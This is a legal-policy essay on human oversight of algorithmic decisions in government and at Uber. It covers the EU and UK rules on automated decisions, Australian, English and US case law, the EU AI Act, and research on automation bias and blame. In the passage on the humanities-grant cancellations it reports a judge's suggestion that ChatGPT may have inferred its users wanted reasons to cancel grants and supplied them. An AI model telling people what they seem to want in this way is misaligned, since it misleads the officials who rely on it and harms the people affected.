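In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), an association of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This change would matter more to lenders and online platforms than to benefits agencies, which seldom rely on the contract exception.

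The proposal has not become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22. The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes several GDPR amendments in that position, none of them to Article 22. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament settles its own position. The existing article and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply until those negotiations finish.

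### Permission with safeguards in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the prohibition in Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means if they provide safeguards.

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22A | Defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect |
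| 22B | Restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity |
| 22C | Requires the organisation to inform the person about the decision, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome |
| 22D | Lets ministers make regulations on several of these points, including which cases count as having meaningful human involvement |

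For Northfield, the notice ending Maria's tenancy would plainly be a significant decision. The interview invitation probably would not be, although a tenant could argue otherwise if missing the interview led to a penalty. The council would also need to check its data, because benefit records can reveal that a tenant is disabled, and the tighter restrictions in Article 22B could then apply.

Huq (2026) emphasises in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards in Article 22C do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the result. The authority remains legally responsible for such a decision, but the person affected has to rely on other law, including the duties of the official who made it.

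Article 22A does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This should make it harder to defend a review that relied mostly on a score. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, gave a fuller account in AI guidance that predates the new articles. Under that guidance, reviewers must weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

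UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it. Article 22A refers to human involvement in "the taking of the decision", so a UK court could look only at the last step and ignore how far an earlier score had determined the outcome. If it gave more weight to the sentence on profiling, it might reach a result close to SCHUFA. No case on this question has reached the courts yet.

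The ministerial power in Article 22D is contentious for a similar reason. Government departments are major users of automated systems, and ministers could make regulations declaring that a light check in those departments is meaningful. Parliament would have to approve the regulations, which is some protection, but it could not amend them as it can a bill. Regulations could still give caseworkers and claimants a clearer rule than "meaningful" does.

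### No human conclusion, no decision in Australia

European law gives people extra protection when no human makes the decision, but in Australia the lack of a human decision left a taxpayer with nothing to enforce. In December 2014, the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid on time, but the office later asked for the interest, saying it had sent the letter in error. An officer had entered some details into a computer template and had not checked the text of the letter that the software generated.

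In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of the Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision ordinarily requires both a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter looked like an agreement to cancel the interest, but nobody at the tax office had concluded that the interest should be cancelled, so there was no decision.

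Justice Kerr, dissenting, observed that automated systems were increasingly making complex decisions without human thought, and argued that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt. In his view, an authority that had issued something in the form of a decision should not be able to disown it because of what an official had or had not thought.

The majority's result is easier to accept on its facts than as a general rule. The officer had not meant to cancel the interest, and an authority that could never correct a mistaken letter would have to honour every clerical error. The same reasoning is harder to apply to a system like Robodebt, which the government designed so that staff would consider as few cases as possible. There, the lack of human thought would result from policy, and the authority would benefit from it. A citizen could not hold the authority to a favourable output. They might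 also struggle to challenge an unfavourable one, because Australian courts often need a "decision" to review.

Several Australian statutes treat a computer's output as an official's decision. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each result as the head's own decision. The Migration Act 1958 has a similar provision for certain decisions of the immigration minister. It also lets the minister substitute a more favourable decision if the program was not working correctly.

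Deeming gives the person something to appeal against and an office-holder who must defend it, but it does not require anyone to look at the case. A department head may be legally responsible for thousands of decisions a day without having seen any of them, so deeming works only as well as the appeals and corrections that follow. It is still better for the person than finding that the authority has made no decision.

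The Robodebt inquiry called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions by government. Australia's Attorney-General's Department consulted on one between November 2024 and January 2025. A narrower change to the Privacy Act, which takes effect on 10 December 2026, will require federal agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in making decisions that could significantly affect people.

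That duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a person's decision, so an agency cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer. This is an advantage over the European approach. But the person affected gets only a general description in a privacy policy, with no explanation of their own case.

### How regulators judged Uber's claims of human review

If a right applies only when no human was involved in a decision, an organisation has good reason to claim that one was. Uber has made that claim in court and to a regulator, and the results show what kinds of evidence count.

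In a 2021 Dutch case, Uber drivers challenged the removal of their accounts. EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that Uber told the court that an "Operational Risk team" made these decisions after its software had signalled possible fraud. The court accepted this explanation because it considered that the drivers had not adequately disputed it. They would have struggled to dispute it in detail, since only Uber knew what its team did. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found instead that, for several drivers, the human involvement had been little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown how qualified its reviewers were.

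Regulators can investigate the facts themselves instead of relying on each side's account. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system temporarily deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

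Uber replied that its policies included human reviews and a chance for drivers to dispute suspensions. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company maintained that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without a human review, and that it had never automated any permanent deactivations.

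The regulator found the opposite. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes its statement: "There was no human assessment here." CNIL, the French regulator, cooperated on the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process" and explains that the decisions significantly affected drivers because they could no longer earn money through the platform.

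The authority treated the temporary suspension as a decision in its own right. Uber maintained that a person reviewed every permanent ban for fraud, but that would not make the earlier suspension a human decision. A driver had already lost income by the time anyone looked. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". A chance to complain afterwards is a useful safeguard, but it does not change how the original decision was made.

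Public authorities also often act before they check. A benefits agency that automatically stops payments while it checks a discrepancy may regard the pause as provisional, but the claimant still has to pay rent in the meantime. On the Dutch regulator's reasoning, either a person would have to approve the pause before it took effect, or legislation would have to authorise an automatic pause and include safeguards.

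The decision is less helpful on borderline cases, because the regulator found no human involvement at all and so did not have to decide how much would have been enough. Uber has appealed, and the two sides disagree about basic facts as well as law, so the finding may be overturned. According to the official summary, the company has stopped the practices in question.

### Deciding whether a person really decided

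In borderline cases, whether the law treats the algorithm's output as the decision depends on what the reviewer could do and what they did. In March 2025 the Dutch authority consulted on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. PPC Land reports that, under the draft, reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. The earlier European guidelines and the UK regulator's guidance also cover the reviewer's authority, competence and information.

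The human involvement in Deanna Amato's case would probably fail these tests. The compliance officer who raised her debt had no authority to reject the averaged income as unreliable and did not know what she had actually earned each fortnight. A supervisor in Allegheny County, by contrast, can consult the family's records and override the default.

Records of how often officers depart from recommendations are the most useful evidence, because an authority cannot create them by rewriting a job description. They need to be compared with how often a careful officer would depart. Suppose an audit finds that 10% of Northfield's automated recommendations to end a tenancy rest on a mistaken record, and that a careful officer would notice half of those mistakes. A careful officer would then reject about 5% of recommendations and would approve 10 in a row 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10),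 so a run of 10 approvals proves little. The chance that a careful officer would approve 200 in a row is about 1 in 28,000, so after a run that long the council could not credibly claim that anyone was checking.

People who often depart from an algorithm's recommendations may still make bad decisions. Kentucky's judges often overrode recommendations, and their overrides were harsher for Black defendants. The legal test concerns who made the decision, while other rules cover how well they made it.

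No court or regulator has reduced the test to a formula. An official with full authority but thirty seconds per case has probably not decided anything, and neither has an expert with plenty of time whom a manual forbids to disagree. These are the main facts to examine:

| Fact | Suggests that a person decided | Suggests that the person passed on the output | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
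| Authority to depart | The official can choose another response without special permission | A manual, target or manager requires the official to follow the output | Written instructions, software permissions, targets |
| Time | The official can read the file before the response takes effect | The response comes first, or the workload allows only a glance | Caseloads, time stamps |
| Information | The official sees the underlying facts, the person's own account and the output's limits | The official sees only a score or label | Screenshots, the case file |
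| Competence | The official understands the law, the subject and what the output means | The official cannot explain or question the output | Training records, interviews with staff |
| Actual departures | The official departs about as often as known errors would lead one to expect | The official almost never departs, even when the output is wrong | Override logs, audits with planted errors |

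## What must an official do before relying on a recommendation?

If an official has the authority, time and information to reject a recommendation, the decision is probably the official's, but it may still be unlawful. If a Northfield officer reads Maria's file and then signs the notice ending her tenancy, the special rules on automated decisions no longer help Maria. Her lawyer would turn to ordinary public law, which governed how officials use advice long before any of it came from software.

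### Why the law looks to the official

Legislation gives public powers to named offices, such as a minister, a council, a chief constable or the head of a grants agency. English courts let civil servants act in a minister's name because the minister answers to Parliament for them. A supplier's model holds no office and cannot be held accountable. Unless a statute treats its output as a decision, as some Australian statutes do, the output has roughly the legal standing of a consultant's report, and the office-holder remains responsible for the consequences.

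The office-holder must use their own judgement, consider relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones, give reasons where the law requires them, and defend the decision if a court reviews it. English law does not require reasons for every decision, but many statutes do, and judges sometimes require them to ensure fairness. "The household scored 34%" would rarely be enough, because it leaves out what in Maria's record produced the figure and why eviction is the right response.

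Judicial review is narrower than an appeal. The court usually asks whether the official reached the decision lawfully, not whether it would have decided the same way. Following a recommendation can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the official made sensible checks, whether or not the recommendation was correct.

### The duty to find out

The main English authority on how much an official must check is *Tameside*, which the House of Lords decided in 1976. In Huq's account, Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, under a scheme the education secretary had approved. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and used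 a statutory power to order it to carry out the original scheme.

The council won. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

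Later courts have applied the duty cautiously. In a 2014 dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that the authority should mainly decide for itself what to ask and how far to pursue it. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, a test lawyers call the *Wednesbury* standard. They do not step in merely because another inquiry would have been sensible.

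The Court of Appeal said in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is for the official to have the relevant information. The Home Office had refused to let migrants settle because the earnings they had declared to it did not match their tax records. The court held that the Home Office should have told them it suspected dishonesty and let them explain. Australia and Michigan could have avoided many false accusations by giving people the same chance to explain similar mismatches.

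Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should also inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. The extent of that inquiry would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the output. At Northfield, suitability is the harder problem because the model estimates only the risk of arrears. An officer considering eviction has to decide whether ending the tenancy is justified, which also depends on why Maria paid late and whether a new payment date would solve the problem. An officer who decides on the 34% risk alone has asked the wrong question, as the education secretary did.

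Reliability is easier to check. In Northfield's trial year, only 60 of the 150 flagged households fell behind, and an officer who doesn't know this may assume that a flagged household is almost certain to do so. Housing officers can't be expected to audit a statistical model, but the committee could test it before adopting it and after each update, then give officers a page on the kinds of household it handles badly. The officer would then only need to check whether Maria's household is one of those kinds.

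The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Bridges* (2020) supports this approach. The court held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by never trying to find out whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose its training data. The court understood the refusal but held that it did not excuse the police.

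### Whether courts should review AI advice more strictly

The legal scholar Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* (2025) Huq discusses, argues that the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough, and suggests that courts review decisions more closely where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk.

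Huq replies that courts could demand more inquiry under the existing standard, without changing the threshold at which they intervene. What an authority needs to know to decide rationally depends on the circumstances. If it relies substantially on a recommendation, facts about the system's reliability may become so central that deciding without them is irrational.

Suppose the supplier tells Northfield that its model performed well in another city, and the committee asks nothing further. Testing the model on Northfield's records would have taken a week. Under the existing standard, a judge might think the test desirable but still find that a reasonable council could have accepted the supplier's word. A judge following Craig could ask whether the council was justified in skipping such a short test when tenants might lose their homes. Huq would have to persuade the judge that the model's accuracy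 in Northfield was central to a rational decision.

A judge could adopt Huq's approach without departing from earlier cases. But claimants seldom succeed under *Wednesbury*, and the authority usually holds the evidence about its system. Craig's approach would be more likely to make councils run the test before anyone sued. It could also draw judges into technical disputes they are poorly equipped to settle.

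### Policies that leave no room for exceptions

An official who has all the relevant facts can still act unlawfully by refusing to consider an exception to a policy. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion. The leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), concerned government grants for industrial equipment. Officials had a policy of refusing grants for any item that cost less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords accepted the policy, provided that officials were willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

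By that test, Northfield's 30% cut-off is a lawful policy if an officer can consider Maria's new payday and act on it. It becomes unlawful if the officer cannot change the response in the software, or if a manager forbids the change.

Officials must not hand their decision to someone else. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let his colleague decide. A council that ended tenancies whenever a model recommended it could be challenged on the same ground.

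Legislation can remove an official's discretion altogether. If an Act stops a benefit above a fixed level of savings, the official cannot make exceptions. Where officials do have discretion, an authority can easily comply formally with the rule against fettering it by keeping an exceptions procedure that staff almost never use. A claimant would need records of overrides to prove how rarely staff use the procedure. A firm policy is not always more dangerous than discretion, as the uneven overrides by Kentucky's judges showed.

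### A prison sentence supported by other reasons

Legal challenges in the United States often rely on the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. In *Loomis*, the best-known case about a risk score, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison on charges arising from a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part and said he had driven the car only afterwards. The judge ruled out probation, citing a COMPAS report that rated him high-risk. The report came with a warning against using it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be.

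Loomis argued that he could not challenge a risk score produced by a secret formula, and that the score improperly took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that Loomis could at least check the facts behind the score, which came from his own answers and public records. The court also found that the sentencing judge had relied on other, independent factors, as ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports. The judge had been free to depart from the score and had said the sentence would have been the same without it.

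Under that reasoning, a score is legally safest when it doesn't affect the decision. The reasoning also relies on the judge's own account of the score's effect, which is hard to disprove. That account may be sincere but mistaken, since there is evidence that a recommendation can influence officials.

The court barred judges from using the score to lengthen or shorten a sentence, but allowed it to inform eligibility for diversion programmes and the terms of probation, according to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*. Reports must warn judges that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and that some studies have raised concerns that it may overrate the risk posed by Black offenders. A Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that these warnings are unlikely to make judges more sceptical, partly because they do not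 convey how strong the criticisms are. Requiring judges to give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score is probably a better safeguard, since an appeal court can examine those reasons.

### Secret scores and teachers' jobs

Houston's school district relied much more heavily on a score. From 2011-12 to 2015-16, it used EVAAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. Education Week (2017) reports that such measures made up a significant part of a teacher's evaluation, and that the district could dismiss teachers based on it. Courthouse News reports that the district announced a goal of removing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The supplier, SAS Institute, treated its algorithms as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score.

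The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Texas, allowed their claim about unfair procedure to proceed. The law entitled teachers facing dismissal to enough detail to show that the district had made a mistake, and a teacher who could not recalculate a score could not show that it contained a clerical error. Smith rejected the separate argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because the Constitution allows governments to use fairly imprecise methods.

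The district settled the case before trial in October 2017. The union AFT reports that the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss evaluation, and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

Both algorithms were secret, so secrecy alone does not explain why the courts reached different results. Loomis could check the data about him, and his judge gave other reasons for the sentence, whereas the Houston teachers could not check their scores, which could largely determine whether they kept their jobs. An authority that wants to rely heavily on an algorithm's output therefore needs a contract that allows people to verify it.

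### Humanities grants sorted by ChatGPT

American courts can also set aside a federal agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its action. A reviewing court considers the reasons the agency had when it acted, not reasons its lawyers think of later.

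In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes how the government chose them. Following President Trump's orders to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the endowment's staff rated grants by their connection to DEI. Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting unit, then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unconnected.

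One of them, Justin Fox, pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT. He asked whether each related "at all" to DEI and requested an answer under 120 characters that began with yes or no. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also linked a project on digitising antique flap books to "inclusivity" because the project would fill a gap in digitisation methods.

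McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the men wanted reasons to cancel and supplied them. That is possible, but a question containing "at all" would produce many weak connections anyway, and someone could have caught them by reading the answers critically. The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, objected to some cancellations, although nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare projects with no evident DEI component but conceded that "it's your decision". The two men refused, and DOGE sent the termination notices under his name.

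In their complaint in *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2026), the scholarly societies called the cancellations arbitrary in every possible way. The evidence fits the usual tests for arbitrariness well.

| Sign of an arbitrary decision | Evidence in the grants case |
|---|---|
| The agency relies on factors that Congress did not intend | DOGE counted a focus on minorities against projects, though the statute tells the endowment to support work on minority cultures |
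| It ignores an important part of the problem | The men did not read the applications, and some scholars had already taken leave from their jobs to do the work |
| Its explanation contradicts the facts | ChatGPT classed a study of plastics and building codes as DEI |
| Its stated reason is not the real one | One version of the notice cited the president's agenda and spending priorities without mentioning DEI |

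The government answered that it was lawfully carrying out presidential directives and cutting discretionary spending. A new administration can change what it funds, and a crude automated sort might be a reasonable first step if experts then examined the results. That defence is weak because DOGE overrode the one senior official who had examined some of the results.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grant recipients, holding that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. Congress had given authority over these grants to the endowment's chairperson, acting with the advice of an expert council. She did not decide the claim that the cancellations were arbitrary, because Supreme Court orders in 2025 had cast doubt on whether ordinary federal trial courts could hear such claims about cancelled grants.

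The judgment therefore does not prohibit officials from sorting grants with ChatGPT. If McDonald had studied the list and adopted it himself, the argument about legal power would have been much weaker. The constitutional objections would have remained because, according to the judgment, using ChatGPT neither excuses nor licenses "presumptively unconstitutional conduct" (quoted in Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*).

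McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports. Her ruling may not be final. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, is considering whether the terminations violated equal protection, according to Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

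The case also shows how much a challenge depends on records. The government first gave the court 27 documents, and none mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record. Without the saved spreadsheets, the plaintiffs could hardly have shown what Fox had asked ChatGPT or how little he had told it.

### Oversight and explanation under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone sues. The main ones cover the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, including many that authorities use in public benefits, education, policing, migration and the courts.

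| Article | Who must act | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider that develops the system | Design it so that people can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard, override or stop it |
| 26 | The deployer, such as a public authority | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, keep logs, and tell people when the system helps to decide their case |
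| 86 | The deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to a person whom it significantly and adversely affects, if they ask |

Article 86 partly fills the gap that data-protection law leaves when a person makes the decision. It covers decisions that an official bases on a high-risk system's output, so adding a human reviewer does not remove the right to an explanation. If Northfield were in an EU country and its model counted as high-risk, Maria could ask what part the score played in the notice ending her tenancy, but she could not demand the model's formula under this article.

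Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require that people be able to override a system, but not that an official examine each case. An authority could train its staff, give them an override button and still allow them only two minutes per file. National public law would have to deal with that.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it appears to have kept the original date. Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that classify them are in the delayed sections.

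### More care as the stakes rise

All these bodies of law require more of officials when people have more to lose. The AI Act reserves its main duties for categories of use it classes as high-risk. The *Loomis* judgment looks at how a score is used, allowing it to help decide who enters a diversion programme but not to lengthen a sentence.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to decide what due process requires by weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to produce a mistake, how much another safeguard would help, and how much it would burden the government. The Court had earlier required a hearing before an agency stopped someone's welfare payments, because the recipient might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews* it held that an agency could stop disability benefits, which did not depend on financial need, before a full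 hearing.

At Northfield, an officer who offers Maria debt advice needs to check little beyond whether the record is hers, because she can decline. Before requiring an interview, the officer should look for an innocent reason for the late payments. Before issuing a notice ending her tenancy, the officer should establish what she owes and why, consider whether a milder step would work, know how often the model is wrong, and hear from her.

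### Why a refusal is harder to challenge than a penalty

A penalty usually comes with a notice that gives a date, a reason and a way to appeal. If Northfield's grants staff pass over Maria because the software has not flagged her, she receives nothing and may never know that a score was involved. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect their rights, and that gaps in regulation will leave some without redress.

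The law also protects what people already have more strongly than what they hope to get. American due process covers property only if the person has a legitimate claim to it, so a teacher with a contract can demand a fair procedure that a job applicant cannot. In the humanities litigation, McMahon similarly allowed claims in 2025 about grants that the endowment had already awarded, but dismissed claims about closed programmes and the effect on future funding. The American Council of Learned Societies (2026), one of the plaintiffs, reported that a separate appeal over the closures was due for argument on 29 May 2026.

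Judges are particularly reluctant to review how an agency divides a budget. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the US Indian Health Service had ended a clinical programme for disabled Native American children in the Southwest to use the resources nationwide. The Supreme Court held that courts could not review that choice for arbitrariness, because Congress had given the agency a lump sum to spend at its discretion.

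Suppose a ministry ranks 50 school districts by predicted need and funds tutoring in the top 20. The district in 21st place believes its score is wrong. It would have to show that a correct score would have put it in the top 20, which requires data about the other districts. Data-protection law and Article 86 would not entitle it to an explanation, since both protect individuals. If it won, the court would probably tell the ministry to decide again, and the ministry could find another lawful reason for the same ranking. A challenge by the pupils who missed out on tutoring would be even less likely to succeed.

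Courts have good reason for restraint here, because funding the 21st district means finding more money or taking it from another district that is not in court. But this restraint leaves authorities under little legal pressure to find the false negatives in a support programme. A right to the service can give excluded people grounds for a legal challenge. South African grant applicants could challenge the rules that excluded them because their constitution guarantees access to social security.

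Money is hard to recover even after a successful challenge. In 2025 McMahon did not order the endowment to pay the grants because she believed such an order had to come from the Court of Federal Claims, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. Guillén (2026) reports in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* that a federal appeals court ruled similarly in August 2026, when it blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but held that agencies could not be forced to pay them out.

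## Does requiring a human decision-maker make anyone accountable?

Many governments' main safeguard is a requirement that a human take or review the final decision. People are accountable when they have to justify what they did to someone who can impose a consequence, such as a judge who can quash the decision or voters who can remove a councillor. The requirement can make the housing officer who signed Maria's notice accountable in this sense without making the committee that chose the cut-off and the staffing accountable too. A court can question the officer much more easily than the committee.

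### What a human decision-maker adds

Even if people predict arrears no better than software does, there is a case for requiring a human decision-maker, because the officer has a name and legal duties. Maria's lawyer can ask what he read, why he rejected a milder step, and whether a manager had told him to follow the recommendation, and a court can compare his answers with the file. In the humanities grants case, the plaintiffs could show how carelessly the government had chosen its targets because two identifiable men had put the question to ChatGPT and saved the answers.

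An officer can also respond to circumstances that nobody anticipated. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, presents this argument fairly before criticising the policies based on it. Judges, social workers and police officers have to treat like cases alike, which favours firm rules, but they also have to respond to the person in front of them, which favours discretion. Green accepts that no objective formula settles the balance. Northfield could write a rule about paydays, but only after someone had thought of them. The officer can take Maria's payday into account the first time he hears about it, and he can show mercy even to a tenant who has no excuse.

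Someone who objects to a decision needs to reach a person with the power to change it. Michigan officially labeled thousands of unemployment claimants as fraudsters without anyone speaking to them.

Defenders of the requirement can add that people who expect to justify a decision have a reason to read the file. But Green cites research in which automation weakened operators' sense of control and responsibility. Having to sign a decision is therefore likely to make officials careful only if they regard it as their own.

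### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 laws, bills and official documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they ask for.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions based "solely" on automation | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An authority can escape the rule by adding a nominal reviewer |
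| Insist that a human keeps discretion | 14 | Allegheny County's statements about its hotline tool | People often override the wrong recommendations |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | None of the documents defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients do not reliably improve decisions |

The counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide. Green searched for recent and prominent documents, and ten of the 41 concern American risk tools that he chose because they were controversial.

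His first conclusion is that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Besides the studies of American judges, he cites London police officers who judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Several of the documents recommend explaining the algorithm's output to the official, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

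Green takes part of his explanation from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "ironies of automation". An organisation installs a system because it performs a task better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its work, which is harder than doing the task. This is less of a problem when the official has information the system lacks. For example, a housing officer who cannot recalculate Maria's 34% can still notice that she has changed jobs.

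Green also concludes that requiring a human decision-maker makes flawed tools look safe. A government can justify adopting an algorithm by claiming that it outperforms human judgement, then answer critics by pointing to the humans who check it. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support jobseekers received, but also called it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. Green argues that if a tool is trustworthy only when officials override it often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

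### When the nearest person takes the blame

The requirement also affects who takes the blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled and the system's reputation survives, even if nobody planned it that way.

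One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a key tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. But plant managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

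Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that public attention went mostly to them rather than to the people who designed the control room, managed the plant and regulated the industry.

Green finds the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief called their work "sloppy, sloppy" on national television, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, which means investigators would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches to avoid mistakes.

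A tool with that record might still help detectives who treated each match only as an anonymous tip. The investigators deserved some criticism for not doing so, as Green acknowledges. But the department's leaders had chosen the tool and were responsible for the procedure for using it, and disciplining two officers changed neither the tool nor the procedure.

Blame sometimes reaches beyond junior staff. The Robodebt inquiries looked past compliance officers to senior officials and ministers, but doing so required a royal commission with access to cabinet papers.

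### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) incorporates many of these criticisms into a list of twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken or too optimistic.

| Subject | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| The technology | It will operate only in the conditions its designers expected; it will hand unusual cases to a person |
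| How people and technology interact | Automation does not influence human judgement; a decision is not automated if a human supervises it; operators have the authority to decide; people and machines do better together; operators have workable means of overriding the system; transparency and explanations improve oversight; oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings |
| How people behave | Operators know what to do; they are able to do it; they intend to protect the people affected |

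Many of the paper's examples come from cars, aircraft and medicine, where an operator may have seconds to react. Its most useful public-sector example is Poland, where from 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

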